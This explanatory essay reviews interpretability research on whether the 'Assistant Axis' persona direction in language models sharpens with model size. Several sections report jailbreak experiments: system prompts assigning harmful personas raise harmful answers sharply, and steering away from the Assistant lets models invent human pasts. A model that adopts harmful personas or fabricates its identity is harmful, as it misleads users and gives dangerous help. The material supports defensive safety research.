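# Does the assistant direction in language models become more distinct with model size?

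## The question and the terms it needs

A chat model is a language model (a neural network that predicts text) that its developers have trained further to answer people as a helpful assistant. The same network can write as a pirate, a therapist or a ghost if a user asks it to. Researchers have found a direction in the internal numbers of such models that tracks how far a model is answering as its usual assistant self rather than as some other character. Whether that direction becomes more distinct in larger models is an open question. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured the direction at several sizes of one model family, so most of the evidence is indirect.

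### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and its state for one token at one layer is called an activation.

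One response contains many tokens, and each token has its own activations. To get a single point per response, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, averaged the activations over all the response's tokens, usually at the model's middle layer. The choice of layer matters because the same response has a different activation at each one, and a model has dozens of layers (64 in Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B).

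An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show how researchers compute a direction. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Two responses in the Assistant's voice have activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), and two responses in other characters' voices have activations (2, 1) and (2, 3). The group means are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the arrow (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), a fixed arrow of length 1 called a direction.

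Projecting an activation onto the direction means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products, which gives each response a single score. The Assistant response at (4, 6) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, and the other Assistant response scores 8.4. The two in-character responses score lower, at 2.0 and 3.6.

Now take another model with the same two means but more scatter: Assistant responses at (0, 6) and (10, 6), the others at (2, −3) and (2, 7). The direction is the same and the gap between the mean scores is still 5. But the scores are 4.8 and 10.8 for the Assistant against −1.2 and 6.8 for the rest, so the groups overlap. *Separation* means how well the scores tell the groups apart relative to the spread within each, and this model has less of it. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Assistant response outscores a randomly chosen response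 from another persona. It is 1 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, where one of the four possible pairs comes out in the wrong order. (A value of 0.5 would be chance.)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. In the toy model, adding five units of (0.6, 0.8) to the in-character mean (2, 2) gives the Assistant mean (5, 6). Only an experiment can show whether a real model steered this way behaves like the Assistant.

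### The Assistant as one character among many

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate what good prediction requires with a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Marks et al. use *persona* for a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way.

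A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if its prompt is laid out as a dialogue. For instance, if the prompt opens with fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully, the model will continue the pattern. In post-training, developers make the role permanent by adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the assistant's turns in such dialogues match their preferences. The resulting default persona is called the Assistant, with a capital A. Marks and colleagues distinguish it from the "AI assistant", the whole deployed system, and hold that post-training mostly refines a character the base model could already write.

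If the Assistant is one persona among many, a model's activations should differ when it writes as a different persona. Lu and colleagues prompted models to play hundreds of roles and averaged the activations over each role's responses to get a role vector. Their Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the role vectors, the same subtraction as in the toy model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a similar contrast, between neutral prompts read with and without a role-play instruction. It uses this contrast only as a measuring scale and does not claim that it is the unique or canonical direction for the Assistant. The looser term *assistant direction* covers any direction meant to separate the Assistant from other personas.

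### What "larger" can mean

People use "scale" for several quantities that tend to rise together: the number of parameters ("32B" in a model's name means 32 billion), width (how many numbers the residual stream holds per token), depth (the number of layers), the number of tokens used in pre-training, and the amount of post-training.

The claim about the assistant direction is mainly about parameters, so the natural test is a size series, a set of models from one family released at several parameter counts. Width and depth usually change along with the parameter count, so a trend would not show which of them produced it. Comparing across families is a weaker test. Lu and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which Anthropic describes in its summary of the work as spanning a range of model families and sizes. That choice is sensible for finding what different models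 have in common, but it can't isolate size, because any difference between the Gemma and Llama models might come from the different ways Google and Meta train.

Another reason to distinguish post-training from model size is that they may affect the assistant direction differently. Marks and colleagues expect that massively scaling up post-training would make chat models less similar to their base models.

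### Four statements inside one claim

"The assistant direction becomes more distinct with size" could mean any of the following. As models grow:

- (a) activations from Assistant responses and from other personas' responses separate better;
- (b) the contrast between the Assistant and the rest takes a larger share of the variation between personas;
- (c) steering along the direction controls behaviour more cleanly;
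- (d) the Assistant stands out more than any other persona does.

One of these statements can be true while the other is false. Statement (b) concerns persona space, which researchers get by applying principal component analysis to all the role vectors to find the few perpendicular axes along which they differ most. Suppose the role vectors of a small model have a total variance of 10, of which 4 lies along the assistant direction, and those of a large model have a total variance of 20, of which 6 lies along it. The variance along the assistant direction has grown by half, but its share of the total has fallen from 40% to 30%, because the large model also distinguishes a hermit from a pirate in many more ways. Statement (a) could easily be true of these two models while (b) is false. Lu and colleagues warn that the leading axis of persona space is not guaranteed to be an Assistant Axis in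 every model, so they recommend computing the contrast directly.

"Cleanly" in (c) means that a push along the direction changes the persona but leaves text quality and unrelated abilities largely intact. A direction can measure the persona well and still control it poorly. There is some evidence that geometry and control are only loosely related even within one model. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages and found that cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. They then gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, each after a prompt to play a villainous character, and steered it away from the Assistant. Steering along a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often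 than steering along the English one. The difference was statistically significant but small next to the differences in geometry. So even if the direction separated responses better in a 70-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one, (c) would still need its own experiment.

Statement (d) is easy to overlook, but it is probably what people mean when they say the *Assistant* gets more distinct. Larger models may tell all characters apart better. To test this, one could compute a pirate direction the same way (pirate responses minus everyone else's) and check whether it sharpens just as much. If it does, (a) is true and (d) is false, and the finding is about how large models represent characters in general. The Assistant's position in a single model does not settle this. Lu and colleagues placed it on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles on the leading axis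 of persona space, and it lay only 0.03 from one end. But they measured three models at one size each, so the result cannot show a trend with size.

The comparison in (d) is also uneven, because other personas appear when a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, asks for them, whereas the Assistant appears by default. Some of the gap between the two may reflect the instruction itself. Lu and colleagues partly guard against this by including Assistant responses to system prompts that tell the model to behave normally. A pirate direction would not have this problem, because nearly all the responses on both sides of the subtraction follow an instruction to play someone.

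### Where the question came up, and the possible answers

In Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure* (July 2026), David Africa and Geoffrey Irving describe the research they plan to do at that organisation. They hope that a moderate number of dimensions, perhaps a thousand, captures how a model's behaviours are related, which would give researchers far fewer things to control than trillions of parameters.

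A commenter on the post asked how well any of this transfers from small models to large ones. Much persona research uses small models, presumably because they are easier to access, and pre-training ideas that work at small scale often fail at larger scale. A personality vector might also stop being low-dimensional as models grow, so a trait that one or a few directions capture in a small model might need many in a large one. The commenter wanted "a scaling law for persona", meaning a formula that predicts how the structure changes with model size.

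Another participant suspected the opposite, that clean, interpretable structure is more coherent in larger models, and pointed to several recent interpretability methods that seemed to give much better results on Claude than on open models of 27 or 70 billion parameters. When asked whether personas would be an exception, the first commenter said they had no intuition about personas in particular, but that in their experience many small-model results fail to generalise. Neither participant offered a measurement. The comparison with Claude is also weak evidence about size, since Claude's training differs from that of the open models too.

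Africa and Irving argue that the structure a model has after pre-training reflects the human-level behaviour in its training text, so a superintelligent model cannot have the same structure. This may be right, but it concerns capability far beyond the human range and leaves open whether the contrast between the Assistant and other personas would become more or less distinct as models approach that level. Marks and colleagues had already called for research on how their persona account depends on "model scale and training".

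Three answers are possible:

- The direction gets sharper, because larger models form a more definite representation of the Assistant and confuse it less with other characters.
- It gets more diffuse, because larger models spread the Assistant's character over many directions and any single one captures less of it.
- Training governs it more than size does, so that two models of equal size with different training can differ more than a small model and its larger sibling.

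The work of Yoo and colleagues gives some early support to the last answer. Within the one 32-billion-parameter model, the Assistant Axis was longer in languages with more text on the web, meaning that the average Assistant activation lay farther from the average of the role vectors. The rank correlation between axis length and a language's share of web pages was 0.904, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Size cannot explain a difference within a single model, and the amount of training text in each language is an obvious possible explanation. It is unconfirmed because Yoo and colleagues could not inspect the training data and used the share of web pages as a proxy. A longer axis also does not necessarily mean better separation, as the toy model with the scattered responses shows.

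## The Assistant Axis in three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters

The most detailed measurements of an assistant direction are those Lu and colleagues published in January 2026 for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone testing the claim about size would probably reuse their method, but some of its steps affect the three models differently, which limits what a comparison between them can show.

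### From roles to role vectors

Lu and colleagues first used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to develop a list of 275 roles. The list includes ordinary people (a gamer, a tutor, an editor) and things that are not people (a ghost, an oracle, a hive). Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. For example, a prompt might tell the model to be a programmer who loves debugging.

They then asked every role the same 240 questions, which were meant to draw different answers from different characters, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. With five prompts per role, this gave 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 per model. For the default Assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses by asking each question five times, once with no system prompt and four times with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

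A model prompted to be a lawyer may instead answer as an AI that can help with legal matters. Lu and colleagues therefore used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify each response as fully in the role (with no mention of being an AI), somewhat in the role (still an AI, but with some of the role's attributes) or not in the role. They averaged the "fully" and "somewhat" responses separately and kept each average based on at least ten responses. One role could therefore produce two role vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

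Each of the 275 roles could give up to two vectors, for a maximum of 550. Gemma produced 448, Qwen 463 and Llama 377, so at least 173 roles gave two vectors in Gemma, at least 188 in Qwen and at least 102 in Llama. A likely reason for Llama's lower count is that it commits to its roles more readily. Lu and colleagues observed that it often takes on a human persona as soon as a prompt asks for one, which would leave fewer half-in-character answers to average. The three sets of role vectors are therefore not quite the same kind of sample.

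The judge could cause a similar problem in a comparison of sizes, because a small model may play roles less convincingly than a large one and have fewer responses pass. In Qwen 3 32B alone, Yoo and colleagues found that the judge rated 82.4% of responses as fully in the role in languages with a lot of text on the web, but only 37.9% in languages with little. Their trends held when they repeated the analysis without the judge, so the filter did not produce them. A size comparison would need the same check.

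Lu and colleagues took the role vectors from the middle layer, which is layer 22 for Gemma, 32 for Qwen and 40 for Llama in their published code.

### Principal component analysis and the contrast vector

The result for each model is a few hundred points in a space of thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean from each point, then finds the direction along which the points vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If a few components account for most of the total variance, the points lie close to a low-dimensional space.

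Suppose there are four roles and each role vector has two numbers:

| Role | Role vector | After subtracting the mean (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | (8, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Tutor | (8, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Ghost | (2, 3) | (−3, −1) |
| Hermit | (2, 5) | (−3, 1) |

The variance is 9 along the first coordinate, 1 along the second, and between 1 and 9 along any slanted direction. So the first principal component is (1, 0), and it accounts for 90% of the total variance. It runs from the ghost and the hermit at one end to the consultant and the tutor at the other.

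The default Assistant plays no part in this calculation. Lu and colleagues bring it in through the contrast vector that they call the Assistant Axis:

axis = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here d is the mean activation over the default Assistant's responses, and r₁ to rₙ are the role vectors from responses that were fully in the role. Each role counts once, however many of its responses passed the judge. Each layer has its own axis.

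If the default Assistant in the example is at (9, 7), the axis is (9, 7) − (5, 4) = (4, 3), which has length 5. Its cosine similarity with the first component is 4/5, or 0.8. They differ because the Assistant also differs from the roles in the second coordinate, which is 7 for the Assistant and 3 or 5 for every role. The first component doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on how the roles differ from one another. The axis includes whatever separates the Assistant from all the roles, including any effect of the missing role-play instruction.

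In the three models, the cosine similarity between the contrast vector (the Assistant Axis in this sense) and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. This overlap is substantial, since two unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near 0. However, the share of the contrast vector's squared length that lies along the first component is the square of the cosine. At a cosine of 0.71, that share is about half, and the rest is perpendicular to the first component.

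Moving the default Assistant to (5, 8) in the example shows why Lu and colleagues warn against assuming that the first component is an Assistant axis. The first component still runs from ghosts to consultants, because the roles have not changed, but the Assistant is now in the middle of it and the contrast vector (0, 4) is perpendicular to it. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that the first component of an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, did not clearly pick out Assistant-like personas and that the default Assistant did not lie at one end. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same number of parameters, the default Assistant did lie at one end. Someone tracking the first component across a size series could therefore compare an Assistant axis in one model with something else in another.

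### What the three persona spaces have in common

Lu and colleagues call persona space "fairly low-dimensional" in all three models, but the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance differed a lot between them. They repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, such as *methodical* and *flippant*, instead of roles. For each trait, they subtracted the mean activation when a prompt discouraged it from the mean when a prompt encouraged it.

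| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components for 70% of variance, roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Trait vectors | 239 | 240 | 240 |
| Components for 70% of variance, traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The content of the first component was much more consistent across models than these counts. Because each model has its own coordinates, Lu and colleagues compared the components indirectly. In each model, they computed the cosine similarity between the first component and each of several hundred role vectors, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Characters like the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end of the component, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other.

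The models agreed less on the later components. Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89 on the second component, which in both models roughly contrasted collective beings (a swarm, a hive) with individuals. Gemma's second component correlated with theirs at less than 0.61 and ran from informal or creative roles to systematic ones. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma was nearly uncorrelated with either.

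The traits gave a similar first component, with traits like *conscientious* and *calm* at one end and *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* at the other. Its correlations between models were above 0.81. This supports the finding from the roles without depending on the particular list of 275 roles. The list matters because principal component analysis finds the directions along which its input points vary most, so a list with many ghosts and bards will tend to produce a component that separates them from the other roles.

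The Assistant lies 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine, where 0.50 is the exact middle. Lu and colleagues give a single figure for the first component rather than one per model, so it can't show whether the Assistant's position changes with model size. Evaluators and consultants are at the same end as the Assistant. The Assistant's position would look much the same if the component were separating sober professionals, including the Assistant, from theatrical characters, which it could be.

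The default Assistant's character also differs slightly among the three models. The role *generalist* was among the most similar to it in all three, but the closest traits were *calm* and *methodical* for Gemma, *pensive* and *educational* for Qwen, and *strategic*, *patient* and *diplomatic* for Llama. A developer who trains a cool, systematic Assistant has presumably put it farther from the bards and romantics than one who trains a warm one. This difference in training could easily change how distinct the Assistant looks, regardless of the number of parameters.

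### How much individual responses overlap

All of these results concern averages. Each role vector is an average over up to 1,200 responses, and averaging removes most of the scatter that affects how well Assistant responses can be separated from the rest. Lu and colleagues did not report an AUROC or a similar measure of this separation.

Lu and colleagues also analyzed activations from 18,777 Assistant responses to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chat models. The components of persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. They think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Persona therefore explains a minority of the variation between responses, but the remaining variation does not necessarily blur the groups, since much of it may be perpendicular to the Assistant Axis.

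The other number comes from their work on activation capping, a form of steering that stops activations from moving away from the Assistant past a set floor. To choose the floor, they projected 912,000 responses per model onto the axis, including default Assistant responses and responses to the role and trait prompts. The average Assistant response lay at roughly the 25th percentile. They call a floor at the 1st percentile "stricter" than one at the 25th, so they seem to count from the Assistant end. If so, about a quarter of the responses scored as more Assistant-like than the average Assistant response.

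That is a lot of overlap for a direction meant to distinguish the Assistant from other personas, but it may be less of a problem than it seems. Most of the 912,000 responses came from the trait prompts, half of which discourage a trait. A model told not to be flippant will probably sound much like the Assistant. The pool also contains roles such as the analyst and the consultant, and responses that the judge would have removed. A fair measure would compare default responses with responses fully in a role, separately for each model.

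### Steering and drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering along it at a middle layer, at every token. They scaled the steering vector to the average length of the activations at that layer, so a given strength is roughly comparable between models.

For the first set of tests they chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, because unsteered models usually take these on while still calling themselves an AI. They combined four system prompts per role with five questions like "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, classify the answers. In all three models, steering away from the Assistant made it more common for the model to drop its AI identity and answer as somebody else. What it became depended on the model:

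- Llama was the most likely to take on another persona, and it was evenly split between human and nonhuman ones.
- Gemma rarely became human. It preferred nonhuman characters with names suited to software or to a myth.
- Qwen was the most likely to become human, often with an invented past. When a prompt told it to be an economist and asked where it came from, the unsteered model named Alibaba, and the steered one said that it was born in São Paulo.

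When pushed very strongly, Llama and Gemma both shifted to a mystical, poetic style, whatever role they were playing. For example, Llama in the role of an engineer began to describe itself as a weaver of the harmony of the cosmos. Qwen also adopted this style under the strongest push, but it kept inventing human lives for longer as the push increased.

Llama, the largest model, left the Assistant persona most easily, but it was already more willing to adopt other personas before any steering. When prompted to be a planner, the unsteered Llama gave its name as Ethan Thompson, while Qwen, given a similar prompt, gave its name as Qwen. This difference more likely reflects how Meta trained Llama to treat system prompts than how many parameters it has.

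Lu and colleagues also tested steering against jailbreaks, using 1,100 prompts from an existing dataset. Each pairs a system prompt that gives the model a harmful persona with a question that invites harmful advice. Without steering, the models gave harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question without the persona. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses. The models usually still engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless, and in some models outright refusals rose slightly. Steering away from the Assistant slightly increased harmful responses, until the steering was strong enough to degrade the writing.

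Pushing activations along the axis by a constant amount can also harm a model's abilities, so the researchers developed capping, which changes an activation only if its projection on the axis is below a floor. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 3, capping adds 2 units along the axis to bring the projection up to 5. They searched for the best floor and layers in Qwen and Llama, and tested the models' abilities on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss of performance on the benchmarks (Anthropic gives a figure of roughly 50% in its summary). These settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

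This is the closest the study comes to testing statement (c), that steering controls behaviour more cleanly in larger models. Clean control was possible at both 32 and 70 billion parameters, but the study doesn't show that it is cleaner at 70. Lu and colleagues searched in each model for settings that greatly reduced harm with little loss of ability, so the similar results are partly a product of the search. They published no capping settings for Gemma.

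The researchers also measured each model's position on the axis without changing it, in conversations of up to 15 turns with another language model playing the user. In all three models, conversations about coding stayed near the Assistant end, while conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI drifted away from it. Gemma also drifted somewhat during writing tasks, and Llama drifted most when the subject was AI's subjective experience. In a separate test, a model's position after one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it gave harmful answers in the next. Position on the axis is therefore related to how each model behaves, but two personas at the same distance from the Assistant can behave very differently. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon was more harmful.

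### What three models can show about size

Llama 3.3 70B has 2.6 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 27B, which is a narrow range for a claim about scale. Each size also comes from a different model family, which is a separate problem. Lu and colleagues used the largest models their computing budget allowed.

The number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance in persona space is the only result that lines up with model size, rising from 4 to 8 to 19. On its face, this suggests that persona structure gets more diffuse as models grow, and it counts against statement (b), that the Assistant contrast accounts for a larger share of the variation.

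One reason to doubt this reading is that, with only three models, a quantity unrelated to size has a one-in-three chance of consistently rising or consistently falling as size increases. Another is that the increases in components don't match the increases in size. From Gemma to Qwen, the parameter count rises by less than a fifth, but the number of components doubles. From Qwen to Llama, the parameter count more than doubles, and the number of components rises by a factor of 2.4. If size were the main cause, the first increase in components should have been much smaller than the second.

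The samples of role vectors may also explain some of the difference. Gemma and Qwen had many more roles with both a "fully" and a "somewhat" vector. The "somewhat" vectors come from responses in which the model still identifies as an AI, so they presumably lie nearer to the Assistant than the "fully" vectors do. Many such pairs would add variance along the Assistant direction and reduce the number of components needed. This is a guess, but it fits the results for traits, where the three models had nearly the same number of vectors and needed 4, 4 and 7 components.

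Even a reliable trend in these counts would not show how much of the variance lies along the Assistant direction. For example, if a model's first component accounted for 60% of the variance and the next 18 for about 0.56% each, it would need 19 components to reach 70%, the same number as Llama, even though a single direction dominated its persona space. Evaluating statement (b) would require computing the share of variance along the Assistant Axis directly.

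Other results suggest that models can differ on these components for reasons other than size. Gemma and Qwen are close in size, but on the second and third components Qwen resembled Llama, which is more than twice as large, and Gemma differed from both. The two Llama models have the same number of parameters, but the Assistant lay at one end of the first component in only one of them. Neither comparison rules out an effect of size.

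The high correlation between the first components is perhaps the best evidence of stability. The models order the roles in nearly the same way from 27 to 70 billion parameters and across three developers, so it would be a little surprising if the ordering changed completely at 100 billion. But the ordering can stay the same while the groups move apart or together, so the correlation is almost no evidence of whether the Assistant becomes more distinct.

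All three models are also dense transformers, which use every parameter to process each token, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's mode for reasoning at length before it answers. They point out that none of the three was a frontier model and that reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, remain to be tested. These limits matter more now because the most capable models of late 2026 are far ahead of all three.

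The study has since appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The new abstract again refers only to "several different models" and doesn't mention a size series, and the published code lists settings for the same three models. Lu and colleagues called the Assistant Axis the leading component of persona space in the January abstract, but in the conference abstract they say only that they find such an axis in the models' activation space. They don't explain the change, but the weaker wording fits the exception they found in Llama 3.1 70B.

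Extending the measurements to more model sizes should not take much computation. Yoo and colleagues recomputed the English axis in Qwen 3 32B with a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions, about 2% of the original combinations. They also used no system prompt for the default Assistant, whereas Lu and colleagues had mostly used neutral ones. Their axis still had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one, and two independent runs of the reduced method had a similarity of 0.969 to each other. A small sample is therefore enough to recover the direction in this model, and the exact wording of the default condition seems to matter little. It is less clear whether a small sample would also give a precise estimate of separation, which depends on the spread of individual responses as well as their means.

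## Other ways to find persona directions, and how far they agree

Yoo and colleagues recovered the Assistant Axis of Qwen 3 32B from a small sample, but they used nearly the same method as Lu and colleagues. Other methods give somewhat different directions for the same model. A trend with model size is hard to interpret if changing the method moves the direction as much as changing the size might.

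### Persona vectors for single traits

A persona vector is a direction for one character trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for finding these vectors in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chen's group found seven in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

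The input is a trait and two system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one eliciting its opposite. In the version that *Persona Matters* (2026) describes, the model answers 20 questions under each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers out of 100. Answers that score below 50 for the trait or for coherence drop out. The computation is another difference of means:

v = (mean activation of responses that show the trait) − (mean activation of responses that do not)

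*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this formula to 53 traits.

The typical failure is that the vector also captures whatever else the prompts change. A prompt that makes a model evil probably also makes it theatrical, and subtraction doesn't separate the two. Chen's vectors were also not independent of one another, and they shifted together when further training changed a model's character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares vectors for evil extracted from character descriptions, dialogue and narration, and all three significantly steered the model. The choice of model that writes the contrasting prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors built with prompts from several different models, some of them small, all worked well in the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, though this is weaker evidence of agreement than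 finding that the vectors point in the same direction.

Yoo and colleagues made the most useful comparison for the assistant direction. They applied Chen's method to the Assistant as if it were a trait, using five roles from the far end of the Assistant Axis as its opposite. In English, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the published axis. The two directions are clearly related, but repeat runs of the axis recipe agreed much more closely, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference. The methods agreed less outside English, with an average cosine similarity of 0.771 in languages with a lot of text on the web and 0.596 in languages with little.

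### Trained linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that learns a direction from activations labelled as coming from either the Assistant or another persona. For an activation h, the probe computes w·h + b, where w contains one weight for each component of h and b is a constant, and converts the result to a probability that h came from the Assistant. Training adjusts w and b so that these probabilities fit the labels, and the learned w is the assistant direction.

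A probe differs from subtracting means mainly by taking account of the scatter within each group. Suppose again that the two group means differ by (3, 4), but within each group the variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 16 along the second. The second coordinate has the larger gap but is so noisy that it separates the groups poorly. For normally distributed groups with the same scatter, the best direction is the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances within a group. Here that means dividing each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which gives (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25).

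The gap between the groups is about 1.5 standard deviations along the difference of means and about 3.2 along (3, 0.25). The two directions have a cosine of only 0.66. A researcher who used the difference of means on a small model and a probe on a large one could therefore find a big improvement even if both models represented the responses identically.

Probes can learn shortcuts, such as detecting the system prompt that comes before the role-play responses. They also overfit easily. A model of 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 numbers per activation, so with only a few hundred examples, some direction will separate almost any labelling perfectly, even a random one. Accuracy is therefore informative only on held-out examples, and related examples should stay on the same side of the split, as in the grouped tests of *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace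 Projection For Modulation* (2026).

Giving the probe fewer inputs also limits what it can learn. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a probe for deception and sycophancy whose only inputs are an activation's scores on the first three components of persona space. This rules out many shortcuts, but also any useful signal outside those components.

### Sparse autoencoder features

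Persona vectors and probes both need a researcher to decide in advance which groups to contrast. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The dᵢ are the learned directions, c is a constant vector, and the coefficients fᵢ are zero or positive. For any given token, nearly all the coefficients are zero. A direction with its coefficient is called a feature, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature does.

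A common failure is feature splitting, in which several features represent one concept and each is active in only some of the relevant cases. Each model and layer also needs its own autoencoder. This makes it hard to use features to compare model sizes, because a difference between two models may come from their autoencoders.

Adelaide Danilov and three colleagues at the University of Luxembourg used this method in *Many Are My Names* to ask what the Assistant has in common with the characters it plays. Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, and they checked the central results on Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 42,500 samples in three settings:

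- In 7,500 Assistant samples, a user expressed an emotion and the model replied as itself. These came from 100 everyday passages, each rewritten for 25 emotions and three targets (the model, the user or someone else).
- In 30,000 role-play samples, the model replied to such messages as a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy.
- In 5,000 story samples, the model wrote a story in which a character expressed an emotion.

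Danilov and colleagues recorded which features were active at the five tokens between the user's turn and the reply, and at the words "you" in the message and "I" in the reply. They kept features that were active in at least 40% of samples at a turn boundary, or 60% at a pronoun. They set the 40% threshold by assuming that feature splitting divides a concept among about 2.5 features. They then dropped features that were about equally active in every setting, and boundary features that disappeared when they reworded the prompt, for example from "You are" to "Respond as".

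Finally, they steered with each remaining feature in both directions, producing 72 outputs per feature. A language model described the effects, and they kept only the features with a consistent effect. These included features that made writing more literary ("narrative"), changed its register ("tone"), introduced a subject such as dogs or teaching ("concept"), or made a character behave more like the Assistant.

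| Features in Gemma-3-4B | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| After filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Narrative | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Present in both Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Present in both Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Some of the few Assistant-inducing features gave characters the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or validating the user's feelings. These trait features were active in an average of 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples, but in at most 2.2% of stories. The feature for validating feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four personas, including the dog. So the role-played characters kept a core of Assistant features that the story characters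 lacked.

The same pattern appeared in Llama, where the trait and identity features were active in 74% of Assistant samples, 56% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of stories. As a control, Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma with 50 random directions at each layer, and none induced the Assistant persona.

This may not be a core of the *Assistant* specifically. In both the Assistant and role-play settings, the model was replying to somebody with feelings, whereas in the story setting it was fulfilling a request to write fiction. A feature for comforting the user may be missing from stories only because there was nobody to comfort. This objection is weaker for a layer-22 feature that encodes being Gemma, a language model made by Google, because comforting a user doesn't require that feature. It was active in between 11% and 68% of samples, depending on the persona, and hardly ever in stories.

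### Why one line is too simple

Describing the feature results takes at least two dimensions, so they don't fit a picture of the Assistant Axis as a line with the Assistant at one end and every other character somewhere towards the other. Danilov and colleagues also found features for what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes from inside a character instead of describing or performing one from outside. One of these features, at layer 9, was active in 7.7% of Gemma's Assistant samples, at least 90% of samples for every role-played persona, and all the stories.

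A crude model gives each speaker two numbers:

| Speaker | Assistant core | Immersion |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | 0.8 | 0 |
| Role-played persona | 0.6 | 1 |
| Story character | 0 | 1 |

The core values roughly match how often the trait features were active, and the immersion values are the observed rates rounded to 0 or 1. Subtracting the persona from the Assistant gives the direction (0.2, −1). Projecting onto this direction, without dividing by its length, gives 0.16 for the Assistant, −0.88 for the persona and −1 for the story character. The last two are almost equal, even though the persona has most of the Assistant's core and the story character has none of it.

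This happens because subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share. An Assistant direction computed against role-play therefore mostly measures immersion and the characters' traits. Danilov and colleagues found no feature for the Assistant's manner of speaking, and concluded that this manner is the absence of immersion. A larger model could represent the Assistant in more detail but retain more of its traits while role-playing, which would shorten the Assistant Axis. Contrasting the Assistant with story characters might show the opposite trend in the same models.

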